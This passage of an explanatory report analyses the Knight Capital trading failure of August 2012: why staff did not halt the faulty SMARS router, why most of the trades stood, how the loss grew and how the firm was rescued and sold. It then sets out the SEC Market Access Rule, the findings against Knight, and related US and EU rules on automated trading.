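Many outside traders also told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that they could understand staff missing the problem for the first minute or so. But David Lauer, who had worked at a high-speed trading firm until the year before, said that "even just a minute or two would have been surprising to me". These traders already knew how the morning had ended, which makes a quick decision look easier than it was. Still, human reaction time explains only the first minute or two, not the more than 40 minutes that followed.

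The staff's failure to understand the problem explains more of the delay. They could not tell where the positions in the 33 Account came from, PMON was giving them inaccurate reports, and they rolled back the code based on a wrong theory. The cause was hard to find, and a more skilled team might also have needed half an hour.

But Knight could have stopped the trading without knowing the cause. Staff only needed to know that the orders were unintended and, ideally, which system was sending them. The balance in the 33 Account was strong evidence that the orders were unintended, because Knight had no reason to hold hundreds of millions of dollars of stock in an account with a $2 million limit. Staff must have suspected SMARS by the time they removed code from its servers. Before that, they could have stopped the orders by disconnecting more of the firm than necessary.

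The less the staff knew about the source of the orders, the more business they would have had to interrupt to be sure of stopping them, which made the decision harder. Knight as a whole traded up to ten times as much as SMARS alone. A technician might reasonably think the decision belonged to someone more senior, and a senior trader might wait for the technicians to report.

Knight may also have had no quick way to disconnect SMARS. Howard Tai, a trading expert at the research firm Aite Group, said every firm where he had worked had an automatic kill switch as a last resort. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to halt SMARS in response to the system's own aberrant activity, but it did not say whether staff had a manual switch. Yet technicians were able to remove software from seven servers, so they could presumably have shut those servers down.

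The evidence therefore supports a lack of authority more than the other two explanations. Knight's staff saw the problem at the open and were able to work on the servers, but nobody had told them to disconnect first and diagnose later. Their confusion explains why the diagnosis took so long, but not why the orders continued in the meantime.

This judgement depends on accounts from a regulator and anonymous sources. The SEC settled with Knight and published no testimony from the people who responded. Allspaw listed questions that only they could answer, including whether the team discussed its options or individuals acted alone, and whether anyone outside the technology team directed the response. If a manager considered disconnecting SMARS at 9:40 and decided against it, the failure was one of judgement. If the rollback came only near the end, staff may have spent most of the 45 minutes without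 a suspected cause, and their lack of understanding would matter more.

Allspaw argues that statements about what people should have done describe events that did not happen and do not explain why their actions made sense to them. A commenter on his post, JC, replied that hindsight was irrelevant because the SEC had required automatic limits on market access well before the loss. That reply answers Allspaw's objection as it applies to Knight's preparations. His objection is stronger when applied to the staff, who had to work on 1 August with the tools and instructions Knight had given them.

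### The cost of stopping

Disconnecting a trading system has drawbacks and is sometimes a mistake. BusinessTech's *Glitch kill-switches aren’t a “big red easy button”* reported that Lou Steinberg, the chief technology officer of the broker TD Ameritrade, argued at an SEC discussion of kill switches in October 2012 that a "human discussion" was sometimes better than an automatic cut-off when unusual trading appeared. The NYSE and Knight had a human discussion on 1 August, over several telephone calls, but it had no time limit after which Knight would disconnect by default.

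Critics attacked Knight for stopping too late. Allspaw (2019) compares it with the New York Stock Exchange, which critics attacked for stopping trading for about three hours in July 2015 after a fault in its systems. He calls the halt a "sacrifice decision", meaning that the exchange accepted a sure loss of profit and reputation to avoid a possibly larger harm. He and three colleagues praised the halt at the time in an article they offered to the New York Times. The newspaper turned the article down and, by Allspaw's account, published a piece arguing that the halt was an unnecessary response to an ordinary glitch.

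The comparison is imperfect because an exchange that halts does not hold billions of dollars of unwanted stock, and investors can usually trade the same shares elsewhere. Even so, a technician at Knight who disconnected SMARS at 9:35 would have taken a similar risk. If the fault had turned out to be minor, customers would have noticed the interruption at once, but nobody would have seen the loss it prevented. In 2015 the exchange's president took public responsibility for the halt and praised the technical staff. The SEC did not identify anyone at Knight whose job on 1 August 2012 was to decide whether to disconnect SMARS.

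## Why the trades stood, and what they cost Knight

By the time SMARS stopped, Knight had traded 397 million shares with people who had no reason to think its orders were a mistake. US exchanges cancel a completed trade only when its price was far from the market price, and most of Knight's prices were not. A check that runs before an order leaves the firm can stop it for being too large or for repeating an earlier one, even if its price is normal.

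### When an exchange cancels a trade

Exchanges can cancel what they call clearly erroneous trades. Nasdaq's rule covers trades at prices "substantially inconsistent with the market price at the time of execution", according to Treasury & Risk's *Nasdaq Cancels Some Trades* (2012). In practice, the exchange compares the trade's price with a reference price, such as the stock's opening price that day, and cancels the trade if the gap reaches a set percentage.

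Suppose a trader means to sell 100 shares at $20 but types a price of $2. If the order trades at $2, the exchange will cancel the trade because the price is 90 percent below the market. If she types the right price but enters 100,000 shares, the order might trade at an average of $19.80, and the trade will stand. Knight made the second kind of error repeatedly for 45 minutes.

In September 2010, after the sudden market fall of 6 May, the SEC approved changes to all the exchanges' rules on cancelling clearly erroneous trades. The changes set clearer standards and reduced the exchanges' discretion. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2012) describes the changes at the NYSE. The exchange could no longer depart as freely from the rule's numerical guidelines after a system malfunction, and members could not appeal certain rulings that it made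 jointly with other exchanges. Events involving twenty or more stocks were treated the same way across markets.

These changes were a trial, due to expire on 31 July 2012. The NYSE asked in July to extend them, and the SEC's notice letting the extension take effect immediately is dated 1 August, the day Knight's router failed. If the trial had lapsed, the NYSE would have had more discretion over cancellations that morning, but only for trades on its own exchange. SMARS had sent orders to several venues.

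The percentages for cancelling trades depended on the circumstances. If a stock's price moved sharply enough to trigger a trading pause, exchanges cancelled trades made after the trigger but before the pause took effect if they were far enough from the trigger price. Financial Planning's *Schapiro* gives the distances as 10 percent for stocks priced at $25 or less, 5 percent for those up to $50 and 3 percent above that.

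### Six stocks out of 148

The NYSE reviewed trading in 148 symbols on 1 August and cancelled trades in six, according to The TRADE. In a notice quoted by NPR, the exchange set the cancellation threshold at 30 percent above or below the day's opening price for trades between 9:30 and 10:15 a.m.

Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Trading Malfunction Spooks Trading On New York Stock Exchange* lists the resulting cut-off prices. Dividing out the 30 percent gives the approximate opening price in each case:

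| Security | NYSE cancelled trades at | Implied opening price |
|---|---|---|
| Wizzard Software | $4.68 or more | $3.60 |
| China Cord Blood | $3.22 or more | $2.48 |
| American Reprographics | $5.71 or more | $4.39 |
| Quicksilver Resources | $5.91 or more | $4.55 |
| E-House (China) | $3.30 or less | $4.71 |
| Reaves Utility Income Fund (listed as "UTG RT") | $0.0497 or less | $0.07 |

All six opened below $5. Low-priced, thinly traded shares are the easiest to push 30 percent in a few minutes. Valetkevitch and Mikolajczak reported in *Error by Knight Capital rips through US stock market* that Wizzard, which had closed at $3.50 the day before, reached $14.76. A sale at that price was void, but a sale at $4.60, almost a third above the previous day's close, stood.

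No big company's stock price moved close to the threshold. Harley-Davidson fell about 12 percent, from $43.23 to $37.84, and all of those trades stood. Of the 37 stocks that moved by more than ten percent while Knight did most of the trading, at most six could have benefited from the NYSE's ruling.

### Why trading pauses and price bands did not help

Exchanges also had single-stock circuit breakers, which pause trading in a stock after a sharp move. NYSE Rule 80C required a pause when a stock's price moved by a set percentage from its prices in the preceding five minutes.

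Volume was not part of that test, so a stock could trade at many times its usual volume without a pause as long as its price moved slowly. Suppose the limit is ten percent, and a runaway program pushes a $20 stock up by two percent every five minutes. After 45 minutes the stock costs about $23.90, almost 20 percent more, without having tripped the circuit breaker.

Mary Schapiro, then the SEC's chairman, said in a statement that the law firm CMS quoted in *SEC* (2012) that the circuit breakers halted some stocks on 1 August and helped to limit the damage. The Industry Working Group (2012), made up of exchanges and trading firms, was more critical. It wrote to the SEC that September that prices "did not dislocate significantly" despite the abnormal volume, so the circuit breakers did not stop the trading before it had done serious harm, and the cancellation rules could not reverse it.

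These accounts are compatible, since the pauses interrupted some of the worst price moves while other stocks kept trading. But the group's description of prices is too mild for the 37 stocks that moved by more than ten percent, though it fits the rest better. Bogousslavsky and colleagues found that stocks in which Knight built up large positions moved by about four percent on average. A stock can easily move that much on an ordinary day of company news.

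The SEC had already approved a replacement for the circuit breakers, called limit up-limit down, on 31 May 2012, two months before Knight's loss. Exchanges were due to start using it on 4 February 2013. A circuit breaker reacts after a bad trade, and Schapiro had complained that a stray trade could set off a needless halt, according to InvestmentNews' *Stricter rules may be needed for high-frequency traders*. Limit up-limit down instead prevents trades outside a set range around a stock's recent price.

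Price bands would have stopped Wizzard from trading at $14.76 if they had been in force for that stock at that hour. They would have done little about most of Knight's trades. If a $20 stock has bands at $19 and $21, a faulty router can still buy any number of shares at $20.40. The bands also move with the stock's recent price, so a slow rise in the price raises the upper band.

The Industry Working Group wanted the plan's second phase, which would extend the bands to all listed stocks and the full trading day, to start early. It saw no obvious changes to make to the price rules. It worked mainly on a proposal for exchanges to cap each firm's exposure. The size of a position would trigger the cap even when the price looked normal.

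### Why cancellation stayed mechanical

The Industry Working Group rejected cancelling all of Knight's trades, even though they were soon known to be unintended. It agreed that cancellation had to remain "metric-based", because discretion would leave traders uncertain about which trades would stand and so make disruptions more likely and worse.

The uncertainty matters because most professional traders offset one trade with another. A market maker might sell 100 shares to Knight at $21 and buy 100 elsewhere at $20.90 to cover the sale, earning $10. If an exchange cancels only the sale to Knight, the market maker still owns the shares it bought at $20.90. If the price then falls back to $20, it has lost $90 even though it covered its sale correctly. A dealer who expects this may stop trading as soon as prices look odd, which is when other investors most need someone to trade with.

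With a fixed percentage cutoff, a market maker can work out for itself whether its sale to Knight will stand. The drawback is that the cutoff is arbitrary. A Wizzard trade at $4.67 stood, while one at $4.68 was cancelled.

The working group was not neutral, because its members included Virtu Financial, Getco and other trading firms that often take the opposite side of other people's orders and would lose if exchanges cancelled trades more freely. The argument is still sound, since a pension fund that had sold shares that morning and already spent the money would face the same uncertainty.

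Schapiro gave a different reason for letting the trades stand. Financial Planning reported that she told an industry meeting there was no good reason to "socialize the losses" from Knight's technology mistakes across the market, and that Knight had to bear them itself. She had no concrete plans to change the rules. In her view, the threat of an irreversible loss gives firms a reason to test their software. That is persuasive up to a point, but Knight faced the same threat before 1 August and it did not prevent the failure.

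### Who gained and who lost on the other side

Apart from fees, the money Knight lost on its trades went to those who sold it shares at high prices or bought shares from it at low prices, and to whoever took over its positions afterwards. The loss came to about $1.15 for every share that SMARS traded.

Investors whose trades stood kept their gains or losses from the distorted prices. Someone who had bought at an inflated price and sold the next day took a loss. Knight said that its own clients were not harmed, which is consistent with the SEC's finding that some investors were, since that finding covers the whole market.

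Not all fast traders profited. A dealer who sold shares to Knight early in the morning and had not yet bought them back would have faced a growing loss as the price kept rising.

The NYSE's ruling cancelled every trade beyond the cut-off in the six stocks, including trades that did not involve Knight. Someone who had sold Wizzard at $14 got the shares back and lost the windfall, while someone who had bought at $14 as the price rose escaped a large loss.

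### From $440 million to more than $460 million

Knight could not keep the positions SMARS had built up. On 2 August Knight announced that it had traded out of all of them at a loss of about $440 million before tax.

The company did not name a buyer. *All Eyes on Knight Capital Group Inc* (2012), a post on the blog The Markets Are Open, reports that CNBC's unnamed sources said Knight was reluctant to sell in the open market, waited until trading ended at 4 p.m. and then sold everything to Goldman Sachs in one block. This account is second-hand and anonymous, but the reluctance makes sense because selling $3.5 billion of stock in a hurry would have pushed prices down, just as buying it had pushed them up.

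The size of the loss also fits a hurried sale. The loss was about 6.6 percent of Knight's $6.65 billion gross position, while the affected stocks had moved by about four percent on average. Price reversals probably do not explain all of the loss, and a buyer taking on billions of dollars of unfamiliar positions overnight would have wanted a discount. The comparison is rough because the four percent average does not account for how much money Knight had in each stock.

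The figure then grew:

| Loss before tax | Where Knight reported it | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| About $440 million | Statement of 2 August 2012 | Loss on closing out the positions |
| $461.1 million | Third-quarter results, 2012 | $457.6 million of trading losses and $3.5 million of professional fees |
| $468.1 million | Annual report for 2012 | Trading losses and later legal and professional costs |

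Most of the increase was in the trading loss itself, which rose by $17.6 million between August and the third-quarter results. Knight Capital did not explain the change in those results. The rest was fees, which were still accumulating when the company filed its annual report, the *Form 10-K*. The SEC's figure of "over $460 million" is closest to the third-quarter total, although the SEC described the whole amount as a loss on the positions.

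These figures are all before tax. Thomas Joyce told clients that the after-tax loss would be $270 million, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Knight Says Company May Suffer More Losses from Trade Error*. The totals also leave out a $143 million write-down of goodwill and other intangible assets and the $12 million penalty that the SEC imposed in 2013.

### The rescue and the sale of the firm

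Knight's shares fell 32 percent on the day of the failure and 63 percent the next day, to $2.58, The New York Times reported. The two falls wiped out about three-quarters of the company's market value.

Customers sent fewer orders, and the firm ran short of cash. In its quarterly filing of 9 August, Knight said there had been "substantial doubt" about its ability to stay in business, according to Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Group Calls In Consultants To Review Systems* (2012). Knight also said there that its broker-dealers had always met their net capital requirements, the minimum liquid assets that regulators make them hold. The SEC found that the event had caused "significant net capital problems". Both could be true if those assets fell close to the minimum without going below it, but the SEC did not elaborate.

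On 6 August a group of financial firms led by Jefferies, an investment bank, invested $400 million in Knight in return for preferred shares. These paid a 2 percent dividend, and the investors could convert them into ordinary shares at $1.50 each. Full conversion would create about 266.7 million new shares, roughly 73 percent of the company, and leave existing shareholders with about 27 percent.

The investors' price of $1.50 a share was well below the market price of Knight's ordinary shares. Knight's accounts valued that discount at $373.4 million, nearly as much as the investors had paid in, and fees and costs took another $40.5 million. Knight accepted these harsh terms because it needed the money within days and had little to bargain with.

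Knight's business recovered faster than the value of its shareholders' stake. Market-making clients were among the first to return, and Knight reported a third-quarter profit of $817,000, excluding the trading loss, the write-down and the cost of the rescue. Book value, the accounting value of the company's net assets, was $4.05 a share at the end of September, down from $14.64 a year earlier.

On 19 December 2012 Knight agreed to merge with Getco, a Chicago electronic trading firm that had outbid its rival Virtu, according to WatersTechnology's *Knight Capital and Getco Complete Transformation to KCG*. Getco offered $3.75 a share in cash and stock. This gave rescue investors who had held on two and a half times their conversion price after four months, but shareholders who had owned Knight since July, when the shares were worth about $10, lost more than 60 percent.

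The merger closed on 1 July 2013, and the combined firm became KCG Holdings. Virtu bought KCG in July 2017 for about $1.4 billion.

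## The Market Access Rule and the other laws on automated trading

In October 2013, the SEC fined Knight under a rule it had adopted almost three years earlier mainly to end naked access. Knight's faulty orders came from its own router, but the rule still covered them because the SEC had declined suggestions to limit it to the riskiest customer arrangements.

### The order of events

| Date | Event |
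|---|---|
| January 2010 | The SEC proposes the rule |
| 6 May 2010 | Share prices collapse and recover within minutes, in what became known as the flash crash |
| 3 November 2010 | The SEC adopts the rule |
| 14 July 2011 | Brokers must comply with most of it |
| October 2011 | Knight loses nearly $7.5 million through stale test data |
| 30 November 2011 | Brokers must also have credit and capital thresholds, and apply the whole rule to bonds |
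| March 2012 | Knight's chief executive signs a certificate about the firm's controls |
| 1 August 2012 | SMARS sends millions of unintended orders |
| 16 October 2013 | The SEC settles its case against Knight |

The SEC proposed the rule more than three months before the flash crash, so the crash did not prompt it either. In the release adopting the rule, the SEC (2010) used the crash as an example of how fast prices can move across many stocks at once.

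The SEC also cited several smaller errors. In September 2008, erroneous orders from one firm pushed Google's shares down as much as 93 percent. A year later Southwest Securities, a broker, announced a $6.3 million quarterly loss after another broker trading through it far exceeded its credit limits. In January 2010, erroneous trades in the chip company Rambus sent its shares down about 35 percent during the day.

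### Why brokers offered naked access

A broker that checks an order before passing it on delays it slightly. Most customers would not notice, but by 2010 some trading systems responded in less than a millisecond, and the second firm to reach a good price may get nothing.

Trading under a broker's identifier could also keep a customer's strategy confidential and lower its commissions. Exchanges charged higher-volume members less per trade, so several small firms trading under one identifier could earn a discount that none of them would have qualified for alone.

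A broker that insisted on pre-trade checks risked losing its fastest customers to a broker that offered "naked" access, without checks. The SEC knew that some brokers had refused to offer naked access because of the danger, and it warned that competition could force them to do so. A rule that covers every broker removes that pressure, because customers cannot switch to a broker without checks.

Nobody knew exactly how common naked access was. The research firm Aite Group estimated that it accounted for 38 percent of daily US share volume. Lime Brokerage, which urged the SEC to act, gave a range of 10 to 38 percent.

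Exchanges had their own rules, but these varied, so a customer who disliked one exchange's rules could trade on another. In January 2010 the SEC approved a Nasdaq rule requiring brokers to control the risks of direct and sponsored access, but Nasdaq then postponed it until 360 days after the approval.

The SEC required the checks to be automatic and to run before an order left the broker, mostly because algorithms can send wrong orders so quickly. In its example, an algorithm sends 120,000 of them in two minutes. Requiring a check on every order also ruled out naked access.

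### Objections and the SEC's replies

The SEC received 47 comment letters. Nearly all supported its aim, but many disputed the details.

Some commenters accepted that naked access was dangerous but saw less reason for the proposal to cover a broker's trading for itself or its ordinary handling of customers' orders. The SEC replied that a computer malfunction or a typing mistake can happen in any of these businesses. Knight's 2012 loss was later an example. Knight sent its 212 parent orders through its own systems, so a rule limited to sponsored access would not have covered the failure of SMARS.

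Others wanted exchanges to run the checks, which would treat every order on a venue alike. The SEC agreed that exchanges' controls were useful but kept the main responsibility with brokers. One practical reason is that an exchange can check only the orders sent to it. In Knight's case, SMARS traded at several venues, and only Knight could add up the total.

Trading firms and brokers also warned about the delay. One commenter said that some small firms' algorithms would stop working if their orders had to pass through a broker's checks. Others expected small brokers to lose their volume discounts and leave the market, giving customers less choice. The SEC conceded that smaller brokers might consolidate and that trading costs might rise, but judged that ending unchecked access justified these effects.

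The sharpest disagreement was about money. The SEC's estimates for an average broker were:

| | Initial cost | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | $51,000 | $47,300 |
| Legal and compliance work | $32,200 | $34,800 |
| Total per broker | $83,200 | $82,100 |
| All 1,375 brokers | $114.4 million | $112.9 million |

Commenters gave much higher figures for technology alone. One put the cost at $500,000 to $1 million a year, and another at more than $2 million a year. A third thought compliance would cost 10 to 20 times what the SEC had projected.

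The SEC replied that its figures were averages and that most brokers already had most of the necessary controls. In its example, 5 percent of brokers would build a system from scratch for about $270,000 each, and the other 95 percent would upgrade an existing one for about $39,500 each. Even the cost of a new system was about half the lowest annual technology cost that commenters had given.

Events in 2011 cast some doubt on the SEC's optimism. Trade groups asked for more time because many brokers lacked the kind of credit and capital thresholds the rule required, and building them could be complicated. The groups had a reason to stress the difficulty, but the SEC accepted that such controls might not be widespread and moved the deadline for them from July to November.

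### The rule, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph (a) defines market access as the ability to trade on an exchange or on an alternative trading system, a venue such as a dark pool that is not registered as an exchange. Some of these systems admit customers who are not brokers, and under the original proposal those customers' orders could have arrived without passing through any broker's checks. After commenters pointed this out, the SEC made the broker that operates the system responsible for these orders.

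Paragraph (b) imposes a general duty on a broker with market access to have a documented system of controls and procedures "reasonably designed to manage the financial, regulatory, and other risks" of that access. The broker must also keep a written description of the controls. The SEC set no numerical limits, because a broker serving small investors needs different ones from a broker serving high-speed traders.

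The Market Access Rule has an exception for brokers that forward orders from one venue to another on an exchange's behalf to get the best displayed price. Commenters argued that these orders had just passed one broker's checks and did not need a second full set. The SEC agreed, but it still requires these brokers to block erroneous and duplicate orders, because a router can introduce new errors.

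#### Financial limits

Paragraph (c)(1)(i) requires the broker to set credit or capital thresholds that limit the exposure of each customer and of the firm as a whole. The broker's systems must reject any order that would exceed a threshold.

Some commenters wanted to count only completed trades towards the limit. Suppose a customer with a $1 million limit enters 100 orders of $20,000 each. If only trades count, all $2 million of orders can be waiting at exchanges before the first one trades, and the customer may end up with trades worth twice the limit. If orders count from the moment of entry, the broker rejects the 51st order.

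The SEC chose to count orders as exposure even before they trade, but it let brokers discount them for strategies in which few orders trade. If a customer sends 100 orders of $20,000 each and only a tenth normally trade, the broker's model might count each order as $2,000 of exposure, or $200,000 in total. The discount is safe only while the share of orders that trade stays near its usual level, and a malfunctioning program may change that share. Brokers must therefore keep checking their models against actual trading.

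A broker may also split a limit between venues. With a $1 million limit and five exchanges, it can allow $200,000 at each. It may not transfer the unused part of one exchange's share to another, because the controls at one exchange cannot track how much of the limit the customer has used elsewhere.

Paragraph (c)(1)(ii) requires a broker to prevent erroneous orders by rejecting those outside suitable price or size limits, judged one at a time or over a short period, and those that appear to be duplicates. The SEC gave the example of a trader who wants 2,000 shares at $2 but enters 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders have a notional value of $4,000, so a limit on value would miss the mistake, but a comparison with the stock's quoted price would catch it.

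Commenters complained that duplicate orders are hard to define, since a customer may have good reasons to send the same order twice. The SEC kept the requirement and told brokers to consider each customer's usual trading when setting the test.

#### Regulatory checks

Paragraph (c)(2) covers compliance with other market rules, and it has four parts:

- The broker must block orders that break a rule it can only satisfy before the order goes out, such as a halt in trading.
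- It must block orders in securities that it or the customer may not trade.
- It must limit the use of its trading systems to people and accounts it has approved.
- Its surveillance staff must receive reports of trades immediately.

The SEC stressed that this paragraph created no new trading rules, and that staff could still investigate possible manipulation later.

#### Who controls the checks

Paragraph (d) puts the controls under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". Some brokers had relied on customers to set up and run the checks on the customers' own trading, which the SEC described as customers policing themselves. The broker must now be able to watch the controls in real time, and only the broker may decide to change them.

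The broker can buy software from an outside company or use an exchange's tools, but it must examine them itself and cannot rely on the supplier's assurance that they work. The supplier must also be independent of the customer. Some commenters objected that sophisticated customers had risk software as good as any broker's. The SEC did not dispute this, and customers may still add stricter limits of their own.

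The one exception covers the common case where a broker gives market access to another broker, which knows the investor behind the order. By written contract, the first broker can hand the second some of the regulatory checks in paragraph (c)(2), such as watching an investor's account for manipulation. It must have good reason to believe that the second broker can do these checks better, and it remains responsible if they fail. It cannot hand over the financial limits.

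#### Review and certification

Paragraph (e) requires firms to review the controls at least once a year under written procedures. The chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place.

Several commenters wanted a risk or compliance officer to sign instead of the chief executive, or thought an existing annual certificate should be enough. The SEC let firms combine the certificates in one document but required the chief executive to sign, because it wanted top managers to take responsibility. It estimated that the task would take five hours of the chief executive's time a year, with specialists doing most of the work.

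### The findings against Knight

The SEC found breaches of paragraphs (b), (c)(1) and (e):

| Paragraph | Requirement | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| (b) | Written description of controls | Incomplete, and inaccurate in places, through the summer of 2012 |
| (b) | A system to manage the risks of market access | Inadequate procedures for installing code, for unused code and for responding to incidents |
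| (c)(1)(i) | Reject orders beyond a capital threshold | No firm-wide threshold connected to the sending of orders |
| (c)(1)(ii) | Reject erroneous and duplicate orders | No adequate check at the point where orders left SMARS |
| (e)(1) | Regular review | Reviews did not consider a malfunction in SMARS |
| (e)(2) | Chief executive's certificate | The certificate did not state that the controls complied |

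The two breaches of paragraph (c)(1) matter most for the loss because either missing control could have stopped the orders even if no one understood the fault.

Knight had one price check that covered child orders. It capped the price of a parent order, and of the child orders made from it, at 9.5 percent beyond the best quote at the time SMARS received the parent order. The cap did not apply to orders for the opening auction that arrived before the market opened, which included all 212 parent orders. Even if it had applied, the cap would not have stopped repeated orders at prices within the 9.5 percent limit.

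Knight's late and incomplete paperwork also slowed reviews of its controls, because reviewers had to spend considerable time finding out which controls existed before they could judge them. Knight first described its controls in a narrative in September 2011, about two months after the deadline, and left out its Electronic Trading Group, which produced a significant share of its orders. Staff were still adding important systems when the chief executive signed his certificate in March 2012, and he knew that revisions were pending.

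Knight's employees disagreed about whether some of its written review procedures required them to evaluate controls or only to confirm that controls existed. The procedure for judging whether the controls were reasonable did not cover checks for duplicate orders or for breaches of a firm-wide capital threshold, the two kinds of check that Knight most needed on 1 August.

The SEC found fault with Knight's certificate because it stated that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, when it should have stated that the controls themselves complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting mistake and that the chief executive believed he was certifying compliance. Eight senior employees had signed similar statements to him. Correct wording would have met the formal requirement, but the certificate would still have been wrong about the controls, so the drafting mistake did not contribute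 to the loss. The signatures are more useful as evidence of how widely Knight's managers mistakenly believed that the controls complied.

The SEC also found that Knight broke two short-selling rules. SMARS marked short sales as ordinary sales, and Knight had not first checked that it could borrow the shares. Paragraph (c)(2) covers proper marking as a pre-trade requirement, but the SEC charged these breaches only under the short-selling rules.

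### The penalty and the consultant

Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, accepted a censure and promised not to break the rules again. The penalty was about 2.6 percent of the trading loss and went to the US Treasury, so investors who had traded at distorted prices received none of it. The SEC took into account Knight's cooperation and the repairs it had already made. It called the violations willful, which in this legal sense means that the firm knew what it was doing, not necessarily that it knew it was breaking a rule.

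Knight also had to hire an independent consultant. The consultant's remit covered how Knight developed software for all its critical business systems, and its controls in four areas:

- installing new code
- order routers
- firm-wide capital thresholds, including their automatic connection to orders before they leave
- responding to incidents

The SEC gave the consultant unusual independence. Knight could not dismiss the consultant without SEC staff approval. Knight could propose an alternative to any recommendation it thought impractical, but it had to accept the original if it and the consultant could not agree. After Knight made the changes, the consultant had to certify them and then do a follow-up review within 180 days. The consultant could not take other work from Knight for two years after finishing.

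### The warning in October 2011

Nine months before SMARS failed, a Knight market-making desk mistakenly used stale test data for live quotes. That error cost Knight about one-sixtieth as much as the SMARS failure.

The requirement to block erroneous orders was already in force that October, though the threshold requirement was not. Quotes based on old test data are erroneous orders, so the accident should have led Knight to ask whether it met the requirement to block them across the whole firm.

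It made three repairs instead:

| Knight's repair | Likely effect on the SMARS failure |
|---|---|
| Run the quoting system only during market hours | None, because SMARS did its damage during market hours |
| Stop the system from quoting after it makes a trade | None, because the change applied only to the quoting system |
| Add the test data to a disaster-recovery checklist | None, because test data played no part |

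The second repair came closest to a general solution. A system that stops after a trade until something allows it to continue cannot keep trading out of control, whatever has gone wrong inside it. SMARS had no working stop of this kind for Power Peg.

Knight did not ask the broader question of what would stop wrong orders from any of its systems. A control at the point where orders leave the firm could do this, and the SEC found that Knight lacked such a control.

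The desk had more erroneous trades in the months before July 2012, when Knight added it to the written description of the firm's controls. For most of the first year under the rule, reviewers were therefore using a description that left out the desk with the clearest record of errors.

### Whether self-interest would have been enough

Knight had a strong commercial reason to guard against a malfunctioning order router, since the failure nearly destroyed the firm. A broker could reasonably argue that firms with so much to lose do not need a regulator to tell them to install limits.

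The argument has some support. The SEC believed that most brokers already used some form of pre-trade controls, and some brokers had given up business by refusing naked access, so prudent brokers did not need the rule to protect themselves.

The trade groups' letters in 2011 suggest that brokers' incentive to protect their capital was not always enough to make them adopt these controls. Brokers had traded electronically for years, but the groups themselves said many still lacked thresholds that would block orders. A check costs a broker money and delays its orders every day, while the benefit may not appear for years. A broker also does not bear all the harm from its errors. Knight's trades moved prices for other investors, and if its losses had exceeded its capital, the firms it traded with and borrowed from could have borne some of them.

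Knight's case shows a different weakness in relying on self-interest, because a stronger financial incentive does little for managers who already believe they are protected. The people who reviewed Knight's controls thought they were adequate. The SEC did not find that the firm had considered a check on the output of SMARS and rejected it as too expensive.

The rule did not correct that belief either, though it had applied to Knight for more than a year and Knight had held meetings, written procedures and signed certificates in response. Each firm had to work out which controls it needed, so the rule depended on firms asking the right questions. The SEC did not report examining Knight's market access controls before the loss. An examiner who asked how the firm would stop a faulty router might have achieved more than the annual certificate.

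### Where the rule stands in 2026

The Market Access Rule was still in force in July 2025, when the SEC (2025) asked for comments on renewing the rule's paperwork requirements. The SEC submitted the renewal request that September. Cost estimates the SEC (2025) published that month, apparently for this rule, cover 500 brokers, far fewer than the 1,375 it counted in 2010.

The SEC has proposed rescinding Rule 611, which protects the best displayed prices, according to the law firm Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2026). This may affect the Market Access Rule, because the exception for routing brokers in paragraph (b) depends partly on Rule 611. If the SEC rescinds Rule 611, it would have to rewrite that exception or leave it referring to a rule that no longer exists.

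The proposal could also send more orders through a second firm. Sidley expects that if some brokers disconnect from small venues, they may need other brokers to reach those venues for them. Those other brokers would then be responsible for the checks.

### Regulation SCI

Knight also failed to manage its software properly. The text of the Market Access Rule does not mention software, but the SEC interpreted the general duty in paragraph (b) to include procedures for installing code.

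In November 2014 the SEC adopted a separate set of rules, Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity (Regulation SCI). It requires exchanges, clearing agencies, the larger alternative trading systems and certain other market institutions to keep their systems reliable, test them and report serious problems to the SEC. It covers a broker only if the broker operates one of those larger trading systems, so it does not cover a firm that only sends orders to exchanges, as Knight did through SMARS.

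In 2023 the SEC proposed extending Regulation SCI to more institutions, including the largest brokers. One proposed test was whether a broker handled ten percent or more of the dollar volume in US-listed shares. Knight's trading made up about ten percent of the market in 2011 and 2012, so a firm of its size would have been near that threshold.

The SEC's *Withdrawal of Proposed Regulatory Actions* (2025) withdrew the proposed extension in June 2025, along with 13 other proposals. The SEC gave no reason specific to Regulation SCI and said that any new attempt would begin with a new proposal. Brokers' software therefore remains subject to the broad duty in paragraph (b), and Regulation SCI's more specific requirements do not apply to it.

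### The CFTC's change of course

The CFTC considered much more detailed rules for futures markets. It followed a 2013 concept release with a 2015 proposal, Regulation Automated Trading, or Regulation AT. The proposal would have required some trading firms to register with the CFTC for the first time. It would also have required the firms, their clearing brokers and the exchanges to each run risk controls, and the firms to meet standards for developing and testing their algorithms.

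The most disputed part of the proposal was letting the CFTC inspect firms' source code (the written instructions that make up a program) without a subpoena. Trading firms regarded their code as their most valuable secret and feared leaks. The CFTC revised the proposal in 2016, cutting the layers of controls from three to two and adding a step before it could demand code, but the objections continued.

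The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) withdrew its proposed Regulation AT in 2020 and adopted three principles that December, which took effect in 2021. They require futures exchanges to have rules to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading, to apply pre-trade controls to electronic orders, and to tell the CFTC promptly about significant disruptions.

The CFTC thus gave exchanges the role that some commenters had wanted the SEC to give them in 2010. This makes more sense for futures than for shares. A futures contract usually trades on a single exchange, which can see all of a firm's orders in it, while a share trades on many venues. But a futures exchange cannot see what the firm is doing on other exchanges. Separate CFTC rules require clearing brokers, which guarantee their customers' trades, to set limits on those customers.

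### The European Union's detailed rules

European law regulates the trading firm directly and in much more detail. The main provisions are in the second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II) and a 2017 regulation that sets out what firms using algorithms must do. Both have applied since January 2018.

The 2017 regulation requires a firm to test an algorithm away from the live market. Someone chosen by senior management must approve its release and any substantial update. The firm must at first run it within preset limits, such as on the number of stocks, the value of orders and the number of venues. Staff must monitor it in real time while it trades, with automatic alerts that arrive within five seconds of the event. The regulation also lists the pre-trade checks that firms must have and requires a kill function.

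The European regulation requires the firm to assess itself each year and write a report, which its internal auditors review and its senior management approves. The Market Access Rule's annual review has a similar purpose, but the rule gives less detail about what the firm must examine.

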